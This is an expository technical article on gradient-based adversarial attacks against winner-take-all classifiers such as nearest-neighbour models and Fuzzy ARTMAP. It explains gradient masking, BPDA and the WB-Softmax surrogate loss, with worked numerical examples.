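# Gradient attacks on winner-take-all classifiers: surrogate losses and how they compare with transfer attacks

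## Why a hard winner gives an attacker no gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. The standard example, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture of a panda. The network labels the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly, although the two look identical to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) trace deliberate evasion of classifiers back to 2004 work on getting spam past linear filters.

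Most methods for finding adversarial examples rely on a gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the classifier's error grows as that pixel changes. Ordinary neural networks readily supply a gradient, but some classifiers do not. These classifiers store a collection of examples, prototypes or regions, score every stored item against the input, and output the label of the best scorer. The simplest nearest-neighbour classifier works this way, and so does Fuzzy ARTMAP, a neural network that learns from a stream of examples in a single pass and stores what it has learned as box-shaped categories. The label such a model outputs has no useful slope, so a standard attack may fail whether or not the model is robust. An attacker can instead maximise a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that replaces the hard decision. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito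 da Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents one such loss, WB-Softmax, designed for Fuzzy ARTMAP.

### Budgets and attackers

An attacker who can change an image without limit can fool any classifier, so every attack has a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). By default, ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It bounds the infinity norm of the difference between the original and altered images. Other norms count the altered pixels or measure the Euclidean distance. Common values of ε are 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a budget above 0.5 is meaningless, because the attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey.

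Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the target model's own parameters, which for a neural network are the weights. For Fuzzy ARTMAP, Cairns and colleagues give the attacker the stored categories, the table that assigns each one a label, and the model's settings. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no trained weights, and Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, treat its training set as the equivalent of those weights.

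A transfer attack does not need the target's parameters. The attacker trains a separate substitute model on the same task, makes adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested this between pairs of quite different models, including neural networks, decision trees and nearest neighbours. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) stresses that only the substitute has to be differentiable. This makes a transfer attack an obvious first choice against a winner-take-all target.

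In a query attack, the attacker feeds chosen inputs to the target and uses only its outputs. These may be scores or, in the most restricted version, just the final label.

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designed it for the model at hand, whether it is white-box or works by queries. An adaptive attack is not necessarily strong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, almost all of which their designers had already tested with what they regarded as adaptive attacks. The usual fault was in how the designers had carried out these tests, and the tools for a better attack were already well known.

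### Climbing the loss

Write L(x, y) for the loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on input x with true label y. Training lowers it by changing the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and raises it by changing x. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

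Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input, and sign replaces each slope by +1, −1 or 0. Every pixel therefore moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The formula comes from treating the loss as a straight line near x. For a small change δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + δ · ∇L(x, y)

If no entry of δ may exceed ε in absolute value, the best choice for each entry is ε times the sign of its slope, and the predicted gain is ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. Tiny changes do so much damage because their effects add up across all the inputs. If a linear score over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has weights with an average absolute value of 0.1, changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score will raise it by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM with ε = 0.25 made a shallow softmax classifier err on 99.9%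 of MNIST digits.

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to digits, which made them hard for a person to read, and the classifier still got 51% right. Their adversarial changes had a standard deviation of only about 0.06 and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

The straight-line picture is exact for logistic regression and only approximate for a deep network, so a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

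xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

The step size η is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget around the original image, or outside the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest permitted value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. It is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. PGD can be much stronger than FGSM. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly, was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so the attack is dependable on ordinary networks.

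Both methods need a loss that changes with x, and gradually enough that the slope at one point is informative about points a step away. An ordinary network's label does not meet this condition either. The network computes a vector of class scores, the logits z(x), and its label is argmax z(x), the index of the largest one. The attacker instead passes the logits through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers p that add up to 1, and differentiates the cross-entropy loss −log p for the true class. This loss rises continuously while the label stays the same, up to the point where the label flips. Szegedy and colleagues define a classifier that outputs discrete labels and pair it with a continuous loss function for the attack to optimise.

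A gradient attack doesn't need a perfectly smooth function. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have a kink at zero, and max-pooling units have kinks too. Mądry and colleagues note that these kinks violate the assumptions of the theorem behind their training method, but that the gradients still work in practice. Flat stretches and jumps cause the harm, whereas a kink changes the slope abruptly but leaves the value continuous.

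### What exactly fails

A winner-take-all decision is a rule that gives the input the label of the single highest-scoring category and ignores all others. A category here is any stored unit that competes for the input and carries one class label, whether a box, a prototype or a training example. If category j has score sⱼ(x) and label cⱼ, the rule is

J = argmaxⱼ sⱼ(x), label(x) = c_J

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) traces winner-take-all to equations that Stephen Grossberg published in 1982 for a network that can pick out the largest of N numbers.

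The winner-take-all rule divides the input space into regions, one for each category that ever wins. Inside a region the label is constant, so its gradient is zero. On a boundary between regions with different labels, the label jumps and the gradient does not exist. Boundaries normally take up no volume, so an attacker who computes the gradient at a typical input gets zero in every coordinate. FGSM then adds ε · sign(0) = 0 and returns the image unchanged.

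The hard winner step is differentiable almost everywhere, but its derivative is zero and so useless to an attacker. Cairns and colleagues call the step "non-differentiable almost everywhere", which is not strictly correct. Sitawarin and Wagner correctly describe the function that decides whether a stored neighbour gets a vote as discontinuous, with a gradient of zero wherever one exists. The distinction matters in practice because software that differentiates such a step may return an array of zeros and no error message.

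A one-dimensional example shows all of this. Category A is at 0.2 and category B is at 0.8, and each category's score is 1 minus its distance from the input x. The true label is A's.

| Input x | Score of A | Score of B | Gap (A − B) | Slope of the gap | Label | Slope of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −2 | A | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −2 | tie | undefined |
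| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −2 | B | 0 |

At x = 0.4 the label has slope 0, so an attacker can't tell from it that the boundary is near or on which side it lies. The attacker can work out both from the scores. As x moves right, A's score falls by 1 per unit of distance and B's rises by 1, so the gap between them closes at rate 2. The gap at x = 0.4 is 0.2, so it reaches zero after a move of 0.1, and the label flips once x passes 0.5.

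With a budget of 0.15, PGD on the label stays wherever it starts. A random start between 0.25 and 0.55 has a one in six chance of landing beyond 0.5, but with hundreds of pixels instead of one number, a random start would rarely succeed. PGD on the negative of the gap, with steps of a quarter of the budget, moves from 0.4 to 0.4375, then 0.475, then 0.5125, and finds an adversarial example on the third step. With a budget of 0.05, both attacks fail because no adversarial example exists. The failure of the label-based attack alone therefore doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists.

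In the row for x = 0.1, the gap between the scores also has zero slope. To the left of A, both scores rise together as x moves right, so the gap stays at 0.6. An attacker might instead try lowering the winner's score, since the maximum of the scores, unlike the argmax, is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. This works at x = 0.4, where A's score falls to the right, towards B. At x = 0.1, A's score falls to the left, so the attack moves away from the only boundary. The competing scores often have usable gradients, but the attacker still has to combine them into a loss that rises as the input gets closer to a change of label.

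### Three places for a competition

In the example, labelled categories compete at the output, as they do in fuzzy ARTMAP, nearest-prototype classifiers and 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers. Only the final selection is hard. The scores that enter it vary continuously with the input, and a white-box attacker can read and differentiate them.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k stored examples closest to the input and outputs the majority label among them. As Sitawarin and Wagner explain, a stored example gets a full vote if its distance to the input is at most η, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour (a different η from PGD's step size), and no vote otherwise. Within that threshold, closer examples count no more than distant ones. The attacker therefore faces two hard steps, the cut at η and the majority count. Changing the label generally requires pushing several neighbours out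 of the vote or bringing several in, so moving the input towards one example of the wrong class may have no effect.

Competition can also occur among the units of a layer inside a network. In the k-winners-take-all layers of Xiao and colleagues, the k largest values pass through unchanged and the rest become zero. While the same units keep winning, the layer's output varies linearly with its input, and the gradient is generally not zero. When one unit displaces another, the input to the next layer jumps, and the slopes on either side of the jump need not be similar. A gradient that is correct at x may therefore be useless a tiny distance away. Xiao and colleagues intended this as a defence, whereas in nearest-neighbour classifiers and Fuzzy ARTMAP the loss of the gradient is a side effect of designs with other aims.

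### Gradient masking and four repairs

This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but gradients are useless to the attacker. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* gave an early definition, using a nearest-neighbour classifier as its example, and observed that such a model is often still vulnerable to adversarial examples that work on a smoothed version of it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masking. They got past six completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs of masking, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, caution that a model can pass that checklist and still mask its gradients.

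A missing gradient provides little protection, as a thought experiment by Tramèr and colleagues shows. Rounding the logits of any undefended network to extremely fine steps makes every gradient zero or undefined, but the network remains exactly as easy to fool. An attacker can still estimate the slope by querying the network at two points a little way apart and dividing the difference in scores by the distance between them.

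Attackers have four main ways to get a usable gradient. The most direct is to replace the hard winner in the loss with a softmax over the scores. A temperature τ sets how sharply the softmax concentrates on the highest score. In the one-dimensional example at x = 0.4, with τ = 0.1, category A gets a share of 0.88 and B gets 0.12. The loss, −log 0.88, is about 0.13 and increases with x at a slope of about 2.4. Papernot and colleagues used this softmax on a one-neighbour classifier in 2016 so that they could run FGSM on it, and WB-Softmax is a method of the same kind.

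The second repair keeps the hard step and changes only its derivative. Software computes gradients in two passes. The forward pass calculates each layer's output in turn, and the backward pass multiplies the layers' derivatives together, from the loss back to the input. If one layer's derivative is zero, the whole product is zero. Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to avoid this. The attacker finds a differentiable function g that gives roughly the same outputs as the hard layer, runs the forward pass through the real layer, and substitutes g's derivative for the layer's own on the backward pass.

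The simplest use of BPDA is against a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it. The cleaned image is close to the original, so g can be the identity function, with derivative 1. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the real layer with g on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and did not work at all against another.

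A third option is to average over nearby points, which suits models whose gradient exists but changes erratically, such as k-winners-take-all networks. In the one-dimensional example, averaging the label's gradient gives zero because the gradient is zero at every nearby point, but the averaged label does have a slope. If the attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input, B wins 16% of the time at x = 0.4 and 31% of the time at x = 0.45, so comparing these rates shows that increasing x favors B.

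The last repair is to train a differentiable approximation of the hard step and take gradients from that. *AdvKnn* (2019) does this for nearest-neighbour classifiers. It trains a small neural network to approximate the distribution of the k nearest neighbours, then uses the network to guide a standard gradient attack.

An imitation of this kind is close to a substitute model, so a white-box attack with a repaired gradient differs less from a transfer attack than the two names suggest. Tramèr and colleagues remark that transfer attacks can be strong when the attacker can turn the target into a nearly identical model that is easier to attack, and they count BPDA as an example. On that view, surrogate losses and substitute models raise the same doubt about how closely the function the attacker differentiates follows the model under attack.

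## Fuzzy ARTMAP and the WB-Softmax attack

Fuzzy ARTMAP comes from adaptive resonance theory (ART), which Grossberg began publishing in 1976 to explain how brains learn to recognise patterns. In *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019) say that ART addresses the tension between stability and plasticity. A network that readily learns new things may lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. An ART network compares each new input with its stored categories, updates one that fits or creates a new one if none does, and leaves the others unchanged. Carpenter, who developed many of these networks with Grossberg, credits winner-take-all coding with keeping their memories stable, but notes that with fast learning and noisy data it can also produce too many categories.

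The earliest of these networks, ART 1, sorted binary patterns into groups without using labels. Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds turned it into a classifier, ARTMAP, by linking the groups to classes. *Fuzzy ART* (Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen, 1991) extended ART 1 to inputs with any values between 0 and 1, such as grey levels, and *Fuzzy ARTMAP* (1992) combined the two extensions.

### From image to label

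Let x be an image with d pixels. Fuzzy ARTMAP first applies complement coding, which lists every pixel twice, once as its brightness and once as its darkness:

I = (x, 1 − x)

The notation |·| means the sum of a vector's entries. Each pixel contributes xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) = 1, so |I| = d for every image.

Each category j stores 2d weights wⱼ. It competes for the input with its choice value

Tⱼ = |I ∧ wⱼ| / (α + |wⱼ|)

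where ∧ takes the smaller of the two numbers in each position and α is a small positive constant, 0.001 in the experiments of Cairns and colleagues. The category with the highest choice value wins, and a tie goes to the older category.

During training the winner J also has to pass a test. Its match value is

M_J = |I ∧ w_J| / |I| = |I ∧ w_J| / d

and the model accepts the category only if M_J is at least ρ, a setting between 0 and 1 called the vigilance. Otherwise the model drops that category for the current input and tries the one with the next-highest choice value. If every stored category fails, it creates a new one with weights equal to I. Choice and match have the same numerator but different denominators, so the category with the highest choice value need not have the highest match value.

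An accepted category learns by moving its weights towards I ∧ w_J. Under fast learning, the only mode that Cairns and colleagues use, it moves the whole way in one step:

w_J ← I ∧ w_J

Since ∧ never returns anything larger than its arguments, weights can only fall.

A table called the map field links each category to a class. In training, the model looks up the accepted category's class in this table and compares it with the true label. If they agree, the category learns the input. If they disagree, a procedure called match tracking raises the vigilance to just above M_J, so that the category fails the test it had passed. The search then continues until the model finds a suitable category of the right class or creates one. The vigilance returns to its baseline for the next input. Match tracking therefore makes the model more specific only where it has made a mistake. However, Brito da Silva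 and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which leaving out match tracking gave smaller models that generalised better.

Suppose a model with d = 2, ρ = 0.6 and α treated as zero is trained on two inputs. The model starts empty and receives the point (0.3, 0.5), labelled A, so it creates a category with weights (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5). The second point is (0.7, 0.5), labelled B, which complement coding turns into (0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5). Taking the smaller of each pair of entries in this vector and the A category's weights gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5), which adds up to 1.6. The A category's weights add up to 2, so its choice value is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8, and its match value is also 0.8. The category passes the vigilance test, but the map field wrongly predicts class A. Match tracking then raises the vigilance just past 0.8, which rules out the A category, and the model creates a category for B with weights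 (0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5). If the second point had also been labelled A, the existing category would have absorbed it and its weights would now be (0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5).

Cairns and colleagues attack this form of the model, in which each category belongs to exactly one class. Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1995) introduced a slow-learning mode in which the map field instead learns to estimate the probability of each class given the category.

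### Categories as boxes

The weights look opaque, but they have a simple geometric meaning. Write them as w = (u, 1 − v). Under fast learning, uᵢ is the lowest value of pixel i among all the inputs the category has learned, and vᵢ is the highest. The category is therefore a box in image space, with one side from uᵢ to vᵢ for each pixel, and it is the smallest box that contains everything the category has learned. A new category is a box of size zero, a single point. Falling weights correspond to a growing box. If size means the sum of the side lengths, then

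size of box j = Σᵢ (vᵢ − uᵢ) = d − |wⱼ|

The category that absorbed both points in the example would be a horizontal segment from 0.3 to 0.7, with size 2 − 1.6 = 0.4.

The choice value turns out to be a distance in disguise. Take a single pixel with value x and a box side from u to v. The pixel contributes min(x, u) + min(1 − x, 1 − v) to |I ∧ w|, and there are three possibilities:

- If x lies between u and v, the contribution is u + (1 − v), which is just the sum of that pixel's two weights.
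- If x is below u, it is x + (1 − v), which is smaller by u − x.
- If x is above v, it is u + (1 − x), which is smaller by x − v.

In every case the contribution equals the pixel's weights minus its distance from the side. Adding up over the pixels gives |I ∧ wⱼ| = |wⱼ| − Dⱼ(x), where Dⱼ(x) is the L1 distance from the image to the box: for each pixel, how far its value lies outside the box's side, summed over all pixels. So

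Tⱼ(x) = (|wⱼ| − Dⱼ(x)) / (α + |wⱼ|)

Carpenter and colleagues derived most of this geometry in 1991. Dagher's *Geometrical-based category choice fuzzy art architecture* (2007) showed that an L1-type distance can replace the choice function, which makes complement coding unnecessary.

Inside the box, the distance Dⱼ is zero and the choice value is |wⱼ| / (α + |wⱼ|), just below 1. This value is slightly higher for smaller boxes, so an input inside several boxes goes to the smallest. Outside the box, with α negligible, the choice value is 1 − Dⱼ/|wⱼ|. A larger box has a smaller |wⱼ|, so its choice value falls faster with distance.

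The vigilance test can also be interpreted geometrically. The numerator |I ∧ wⱼ| is d minus the size the box would have if it grew just enough to include x. A category therefore passes only if its enlarged box has size d(1 − ρ) or less, and no box ever exceeds that limit. Equivalently, it passes if x lies within an L1 distance of |wⱼ| − ρd from the box. In two dimensions, the points that meet this condition form an octagon around a rectangle, or a diamond around a single point. *Category regions as new geometrical concepts in Fuzzy-ART and Fuzzy-ARTMAP* (2002) describes the general shapes.

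Carpenter and colleagues illustrated the process by feeding an unlabelled Fuzzy ART network random points from the unit square with ρ = 0.4, which limits each box's width plus height to 1.2. The boxes grew until eight covered the square, and learning stopped. When they ran the same points without complement coding, the weights shrank towards zero and the network kept creating categories, with the old ones clustered uselessly near the origin.

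With images and high vigilance, however, most categories contain only one image. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so at ρ = 0.9, the setting Cairns and colleagues use to compare defences, a box may have a total size of at most 78.4, or 0.1 per pixel on average. Few pairs of handwritten digits are that similar. After one pass through 60,000 training images, Cairns and colleagues' undefended model had about 56,000 categories. Only about 4,000 images can have joined an existing category, so at least about 52,000 categories must contain a single image. The figures are similar for the other datasets: about 57,000 categories from 60,000 images of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, and 114,000 from 124,800 handwritten letters in EMNIST-Letters.

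For a category that is a single image, |wⱼ| = d, and the choice value is (d − Dⱼ) / (α + d). Among such categories, the stored image with the smallest L1 distance from the input has the highest choice value, so in these experiments Fuzzy ARTMAP is close to a one-nearest-neighbour classifier. Carpenter and colleagues had already written in 1991 that at very high vigilance the network learns individual examples instead of prototypes. In *Fuzzy ARTMAP systems with graded signal function and with point-box coding*, Carpenter and Kopčo (2014) tested a variant in which every box stays a point and the model stores an input only if it misclassified that input. This variant was more accurate than the other versions they tried, though it can need a lot of memory.

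Cairns and colleagues also define a second kind of box, easily confused with the usual one, which they use to monitor training. It lies in the 2d-dimensional coded space and runs from wⱼ up to 1 in every coordinate. All these boxes extend to the same corner, so categories that are well apart in image space still overlap in coded space. The paper's overlap measure ranges from 0 to 1, and for any two point categories it equals 1 − D/d, where D is the L1 distance between the points. For example, the categories at (0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.5) have an overlap of 0.8. The measure therefore shows how near two categories are, and a high value doesn't mean that their boxes intersect in image space.

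### Slopes of the choice values

An attacker needs to know how the choice values change with each pixel, and the distance formula answers this at once. For pixel i and category j, the slope of Tⱼ is

- +1 / (α + |wⱼ|) if xᵢ is below uᵢ,
- 0 if xᵢ is between uᵢ and vᵢ,
- −1 / (α + |wⱼ|) if xᵢ is above vᵢ.

The choice value rises at a constant rate as a pixel's value approaches the box's range for that pixel, and stops changing once it is inside. Because this holds for each pixel separately, an image can lie outside a box and still have many pixels with slope 0.

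Differentiating the original formula gives the same result if the attacker accounts for complement coding. Each pixel enters the formula twice, and brightening it raises one copy and lowers the other, so its gradient is the gradient for the first copy minus the gradient for the second. An attacker who changed the 2d coded values independently could produce a vector that doesn't correspond to any image.

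Each pixel's slope is small, but the effects add up over many pixels. A point category on MNIST has a slope of about 1/784, or 0.0013, per pixel. At ρ = 0.9 no box can have |wⱼ| below 705.6, so all non-zero slopes lie between about 0.0013 and 0.0014. If an attacker moves all 784 pixels towards a stored image by 0.1 each, without overshooting, the choice value of that image's point category rises by 0.1.

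Each choice value therefore consists of flat and sloping linear pieces, with kinks only where a pixel equals a stored bound, so it has an exact slope at almost every image. The label's slope is zero almost everywhere, as with any winner-take-all classifier. This remains true when categories tie, which under L1 distance can happen across whole regions. For example, point categories at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) are equally far from every input whose first pixel is below 0.3 and whose second is above 0.7. The older category wins ties, so the label is constant throughout that region.

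The standard choice function is flat inside a box by design. Carpenter and Kopčo also tested a graded choice function, which gives an input near the centre of a box a higher value than one near its edge. They reported better accuracy than with the standard function, mainly because the graded version can follow class boundaries that are not parallel to the axes. The graded version would also give an attacker a slope to follow inside the box.

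### The WB-Softmax loss

The choice values are readable and have known slopes, so the attacker's remaining problem is the hard selection of the winner. WB-Softmax (the WB stands for white-box) replaces it with a softmax. The first step gives every category a share of a total of 1, according to its choice value:

qⱼ = exp(Tⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Tₖ/τ)

The next step uses the map field to add up the shares by class, so that p_c is the sum of qⱼ over all categories that carry label c. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's share:

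L = −log p_y

The attack maximises L. One passage in the paper describes maximising the class share instead, which would make the true label more secure, but the algorithm correctly raises the loss. Cairns and colleagues add up the shares instead of taking only the best category of each class, so that the gradient stays informative when several categories of one class are close competitors. Members of the group had presented the method a month earlier in a conference poster, *Robustness of Fuzzy ARTMAP to Adversarial Attacks and Progressive Adversarial Training* (2026).

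They use τ = 0.01, after experiments with several temperatures. For a point category, the choice value is 1 minus the average difference per pixel between the input and the stored image. If one stored image is further from the input than another by an average of 0.01 per pixel, its share is smaller by a factor of e, about 2.7. If it is further by 0.05, the factor is e⁵, about 148. The nearest few categories therefore dominate the loss. Because the difference is averaged over pixels, τ has the same meaning for images of any size.

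An earlier model in this family, ART-EMAP (1995), also softened the choice values and added them up by class. As Brito da Silva and colleagues describe it, ART-EMAP trains exactly like Fuzzy ARTMAP but predicts differently. It raises every choice value T to a power p, divides by the total, adds up the results by class with the map field, and picks the class with the largest sum. When the choice values are close to 1, Tᵖ is close to exp(p(T − 1)), so this rule is nearly a softmax with τ = 1/p. WB-Softmax at τ = 0.01 is therefore roughly ART-EMAP's prediction rule with p = 100. ART-EMAP used this rule to handle noisy or ambiguous inputs, whereas Cairns and colleagues leave the model's predictions unchanged and use the softened version only to guide the attack.

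### Which way the gradient points

The gradient of the loss has a compact form that shows what the attack does to an image. Write the loss as a difference of two logarithms:

L = log Σ_all exp(Tⱼ/τ) − log Σ_right exp(Tⱼ/τ)

The first sum covers all categories and the second only those of the true class. The derivative of such a logarithm is 1/τ times a weighted average of the slopes of the choice values, in which each category counts in proportion to exp(Tⱼ/τ). Let S_right be this average over the categories of the true class and S_wrong the average over all others. The true class holds a share p_y of the total, so the average over all categories is p_y · S_right + (1 − p_y) · S_wrong. Subtracting S_right leaves

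∇L = ((1 − p_y) / τ) · (S_wrong − S_right)

The bracketed term points towards the nearest wrong categories and away from the nearest right ones. The factor in front is positive and the same for every pixel. It is tiny when the model strongly favours the true class, but PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a tiny gradient produces the same step as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero.

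Suppose only two categories matter, and for some pixel the right one stores the value a and the wrong one stores b. While the pixel is between a and b, moving it towards b lowers the right category's choice value and raises the wrong one's, so both slopes help the attacker. Outside that range, both stored values lie in the same direction and the slopes cancel. Changing a background pixel that is black in both stored images therefore doesn't help the attacker, even though the budget allows it. The useful pixels are those where the stored images differ and the input has not already gone past b.

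The cancellation is exact only for boxes of the same size. If the wrong category's box is larger, its slope is slightly steeper, so moving the pixel towards both boxes raises the wrong category's score a little more. The difference may be only a tenth of the slope, but the sign function turns it into a full step.

If the image lies inside a box of the true class, that category's slopes are all zero and it contributes nothing to S_right. The attack still has a direction to follow, because any wrong category whose box doesn't contain the image has slopes that point towards that box. This is an advantage over only lowering the winner's choice value, which would give no direction from inside the winner's box.

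### The attack on two categories

The WB-Softmax attack is ordinary PGD with the WB-Softmax loss, a random start and a step size of ε/4. At each step the attacker codes the current image, computes all the choice values, shares and the loss, and differentiates the loss automatically with respect to the pixels. Cairns and colleagues take 20 steps, so a pixel can move up to five times the budget in total, enough to cross the permitted range and come back.

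The two categories from the training example are enough to follow the attack by hand. Class A has a point category at (0.3, 0.5) and class B has one at (0.7, 0.5). Let α be negligible and τ = 0.01. The input is (0.45, 0.5), with true label A. The budget is ε = 0.1, so each step is 0.025. To keep the arithmetic simple, the attack starts from the input itself.

The input is at distance 0.15 from A's category and 0.25 from B's. Both categories have |w| = 2, so the choice values are 1 − 0.15/2 = 0.925 and 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. The difference of 0.05 is five times τ, so class A's share is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.993. In the first coordinate, A's choice value has slope −1/2 and B's has slope +1/2, so S_wrong − S_right = 1 and the slope of the loss is 0.0067 / 0.01 = 0.67. The second coordinate has the same value in both categories, so its two slopes cancel and it stays at 0.5.

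| Steps taken | First coordinate | T of A | T of B | Share of A | Loss | Slope of the loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.67 | A |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.9125 | 0.8875 | 0.924 | 0.079 | 7.6 | A |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 50 | A (tie, older wins) |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.8875 | 0.9125 | 0.076 | 2.579 | 92 | B |

The label flips on the third step, after a total change of 0.075. Any budget above 0.05 would have been enough, because the boundary is at 0.5. The slope of the loss grows more than a hundredfold, but all three steps have the same length because the attack uses only the slope's sign. A random start makes little difference here, because even from the least favourable value of the first coordinate, 0.35, the attack would cross the boundary on its seventh step.

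On real data the calculation is the same but much larger. With 56,000 categories and 1,568 coded values per MNIST image, each step compares about 88 million pairs of numbers, so 20 steps take nearly 1.8 billion comparisons per image. Cairns and colleagues therefore attack a fixed sample of 1,000 correctly classified test images instead of the full test sets. At the largest budget, 0.35, the attack fools undefended models on 89% to 100% of these images, depending on the dataset.

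### What the softmax replaces, and what the loss omits

The WB-Softmax loss computes the coding and the choice values exactly as the model does, but it replaces the winner step with a softmax on both the forward and backward passes. BPDA replaces only a hard layer's derivative, so it would keep the real winner on the forward pass. Cairns and colleagues nevertheless describe BPDA as a more aggressive intervention than their own, because WB-Softmax leaves the model's forward computation unchanged and introduces smoothness only in the loss. This is true of the coding and the choice values, but not of the winner step. The advantage of using the softmax on both passes is that WB-Softmax follows the exact gradient of the function it maximises, whereas a BPDA gradient generally isn't the gradient of any function.

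For Fuzzy ARTMAP, the choice between the two makes little difference. Suppose an attacker used BPDA with the same softmax as the stand-in for the winner step, and the loss was the negative of the true class's output, which is 1 if that class wins and 0 otherwise. The backward pass would then return the gradient of −p_y, which is the gradient of −log p_y multiplied by p_y. Since p_y is positive and the same for every pixel, the two gradients have the same signs, and PGD would take exactly the same steps. A smooth forward pass weakened the attacks of Athalye and colleagues on deep networks, where it gives later layers inputs that the real forward pass would never produce. In Fuzzy ARTMAP, the winner step is followed only by a lookup of the winner's class.

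The loss uses only choice values and omits the original model's vigilance test. It is still complete for a model that predicts as Cairns and colleagues describe, by the competition followed by the map field. But in the account by Brito da Silva and colleagues, prediction runs the same search as training, including the vigilance test, so the category with the highest choice value doesn't always decide the label.

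Another example, again with ρ = 0.6, has a class A box that extends from 0.1 to 0.5 in both coordinates and a class B point at (0.7, 0.3). The input (0.55, 0.3) is 0.05 outside the box. The box has |w| = 1.2, so its choice value is 1.15 / 1.2 = 0.958, higher than B's 0.925. But its match value is only 1.15 / 2 = 0.575, which fails the test, while B's is 0.925 and passes. A model that applies the test outputs B, although WB-Softmax gives class A a share of 0.97. If the true label is B, the loss is already high and gives little indication that the model is still right. If no stored category passes, the search ends at an unused category with no class, and the software needs another rule to produce a label. An attacker can still check every candidate image on the real model, but the gradient used to produce the image does not reflect the test.

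## When the surrogate loss and the model disagree

The WB-Softmax loss can disagree with the label even when the model applies no vigilance test. Fuzzy ARTMAP outputs the class of a single winning category, but the loss adds up the shares of all categories, so many losing categories together can outweigh the winner. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. An attack on an inconsistent loss can fail even with a perfect optimiser, because the image with the highest loss within the budget may be one that the model still labels correctly. Inconsistency is a separate problem from a missing gradient. The label itself is a consistent objective, since it changes exactly when the attack succeeds, but it provides no gradient for the attack to follow.

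Tramèr and colleagues found an inconsistent loss in the published evaluation of a defence that trains one detector per class and outputs the class whose detector scores highest. The defence's designers had attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising every detector's score equally increases that loss without changing the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead took each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the highest score among the other classes. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, though part of the drop may have come from trying every class.

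An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. Another defence in the same study took a majority vote of three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' class probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because two networks can decide the vote however confident the third is. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%.

### A crowd of losing categories

Suppose one class-A category has a choice value of 0.95 for an image, and 100 class-B categories each have 0.92. The model outputs A. At τ = 0.01, each class-B category has e⁻³, or about 0.05, of the winner's weight in the softmax. Together the 100 have almost five times the winner's weight, so class A's share is 17%. At τ = 0.005, each has e⁻⁶ of the winner's weight, and class A's share is 80%.

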